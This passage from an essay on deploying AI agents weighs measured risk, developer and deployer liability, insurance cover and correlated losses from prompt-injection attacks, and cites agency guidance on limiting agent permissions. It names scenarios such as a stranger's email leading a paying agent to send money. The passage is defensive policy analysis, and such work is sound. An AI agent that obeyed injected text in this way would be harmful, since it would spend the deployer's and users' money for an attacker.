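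A company can reasonably deploy an agent on the basis of measured risk if it could afford the losses even if every attack succeeded until the company noticed. An agent that makes payments with a $100 daily limit passes this test, because a week of unnoticed theft costs at most $700. The research assistant also passes if nobody acts on its reports without checking them. The coding agent with access to live systems fails, because one successful attack could cost $50,000 and the company may not learn of it for months. Willison has the better argument about that agent, at least until attacks like Rehberger's become much harder to find. Anthropic's own advice to review high-stakes changes by hand is partly in line with his view.

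### Who pays for a successful attack?

The developer, the deployer and the user each control different parts of the risk. The developer can lower p by training the model. The deployer decides what the agent may do, which largely determines K. The user may choose the tools and approve the actions, and may also bear the losses. If the deployer doesn't bear the user's losses, its K is too low and it will deploy agents that cost society more than they earn.

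When an agent causes a loss, the company that deployed it may blame the developer, and the developer may reply that the company configured the agent badly. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports this prediction from AIUC, a company in the AI insurance market. A contract can settle part of the dispute in advance. For example, if the contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees of $20,000 and an attack causes a $500,000 loss, the deployer has to cover the other $480,000 itself or through insurance.

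It is often unclear whether insurance covers losses from such an attack. Older policies rarely mentioned AI, so insurers sometimes ended up covering AI losses they had never priced, which lawyers call "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard US general liability insurance forms introduced an optional exclusion for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Its definition of generative AI includes trained models that can produce text or code, so most agents would fall under it.

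Cyber insurance is more relevant. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording rather than adding exclusions. But most policies are written for a specific security event, such as someone gaining unauthorised access. When an agent is hijacked, the involvement of an attacker should help the claim, but nobody has broken in or stolen a password, because the agent uses access that the company gave it on purpose.

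*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It treats whether a prompt injection counts as unauthorised access under a cyber policy as an open question. The comparison relies on insurers' public statements, so an insurer may not pay for a threat it advertises as covered. For agents with the lethal trifecta, the paper recommends controls before coverage. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing AI cover separately in several kinds of policy, which can leave a loss that no policy covers. A deployer would do well to ask its insurer whether a particular attack is covered, such as a stranger's email that leads an agent to make a payment with valid credentials, and get the answer in writing.

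Insurers also worry about many customers losing money at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will rarely pay more than $20 million in a year. If all the companies run the same model and one text hijacks every agent, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. Leung and colleagues consider this dependence on a few models the only genuinely new insurance problem among the hard cases they examined. The risk is greater still because an attack on a strong model often works on others too.

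Governments have mostly given advice on what to deploy. In December 2025 David C wrote that a system that can't tolerate the risk remaining after all precautions may not be a good use for a language model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. It also recommends expanding an agent's permissions gradually and putting reversibility ahead of efficiency.

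By this standard, the research assistant is acceptable, but the coding agent with access to live systems is not. Whether the paying agent is acceptable depends on its spending limit and on what else it can see. Many companies already ignore the agencies' advice, and the agencies say that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

The agencies also rely heavily on human approval for high-impact actions, though human approval did badly in Anthropic's experiment. They do want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. An organisation that reserves approval for a few serious actions a week, and gives the reviewer time to check them, might get much better results than the testers did.

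The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners leave each organisation to decide who pays for a loss, and advise it to define legal accountability and ownership of the risk in its policies. An internal policy can decide which department's budget takes the loss, but it can't bind the developer, the insurer or a customer who has lost money.
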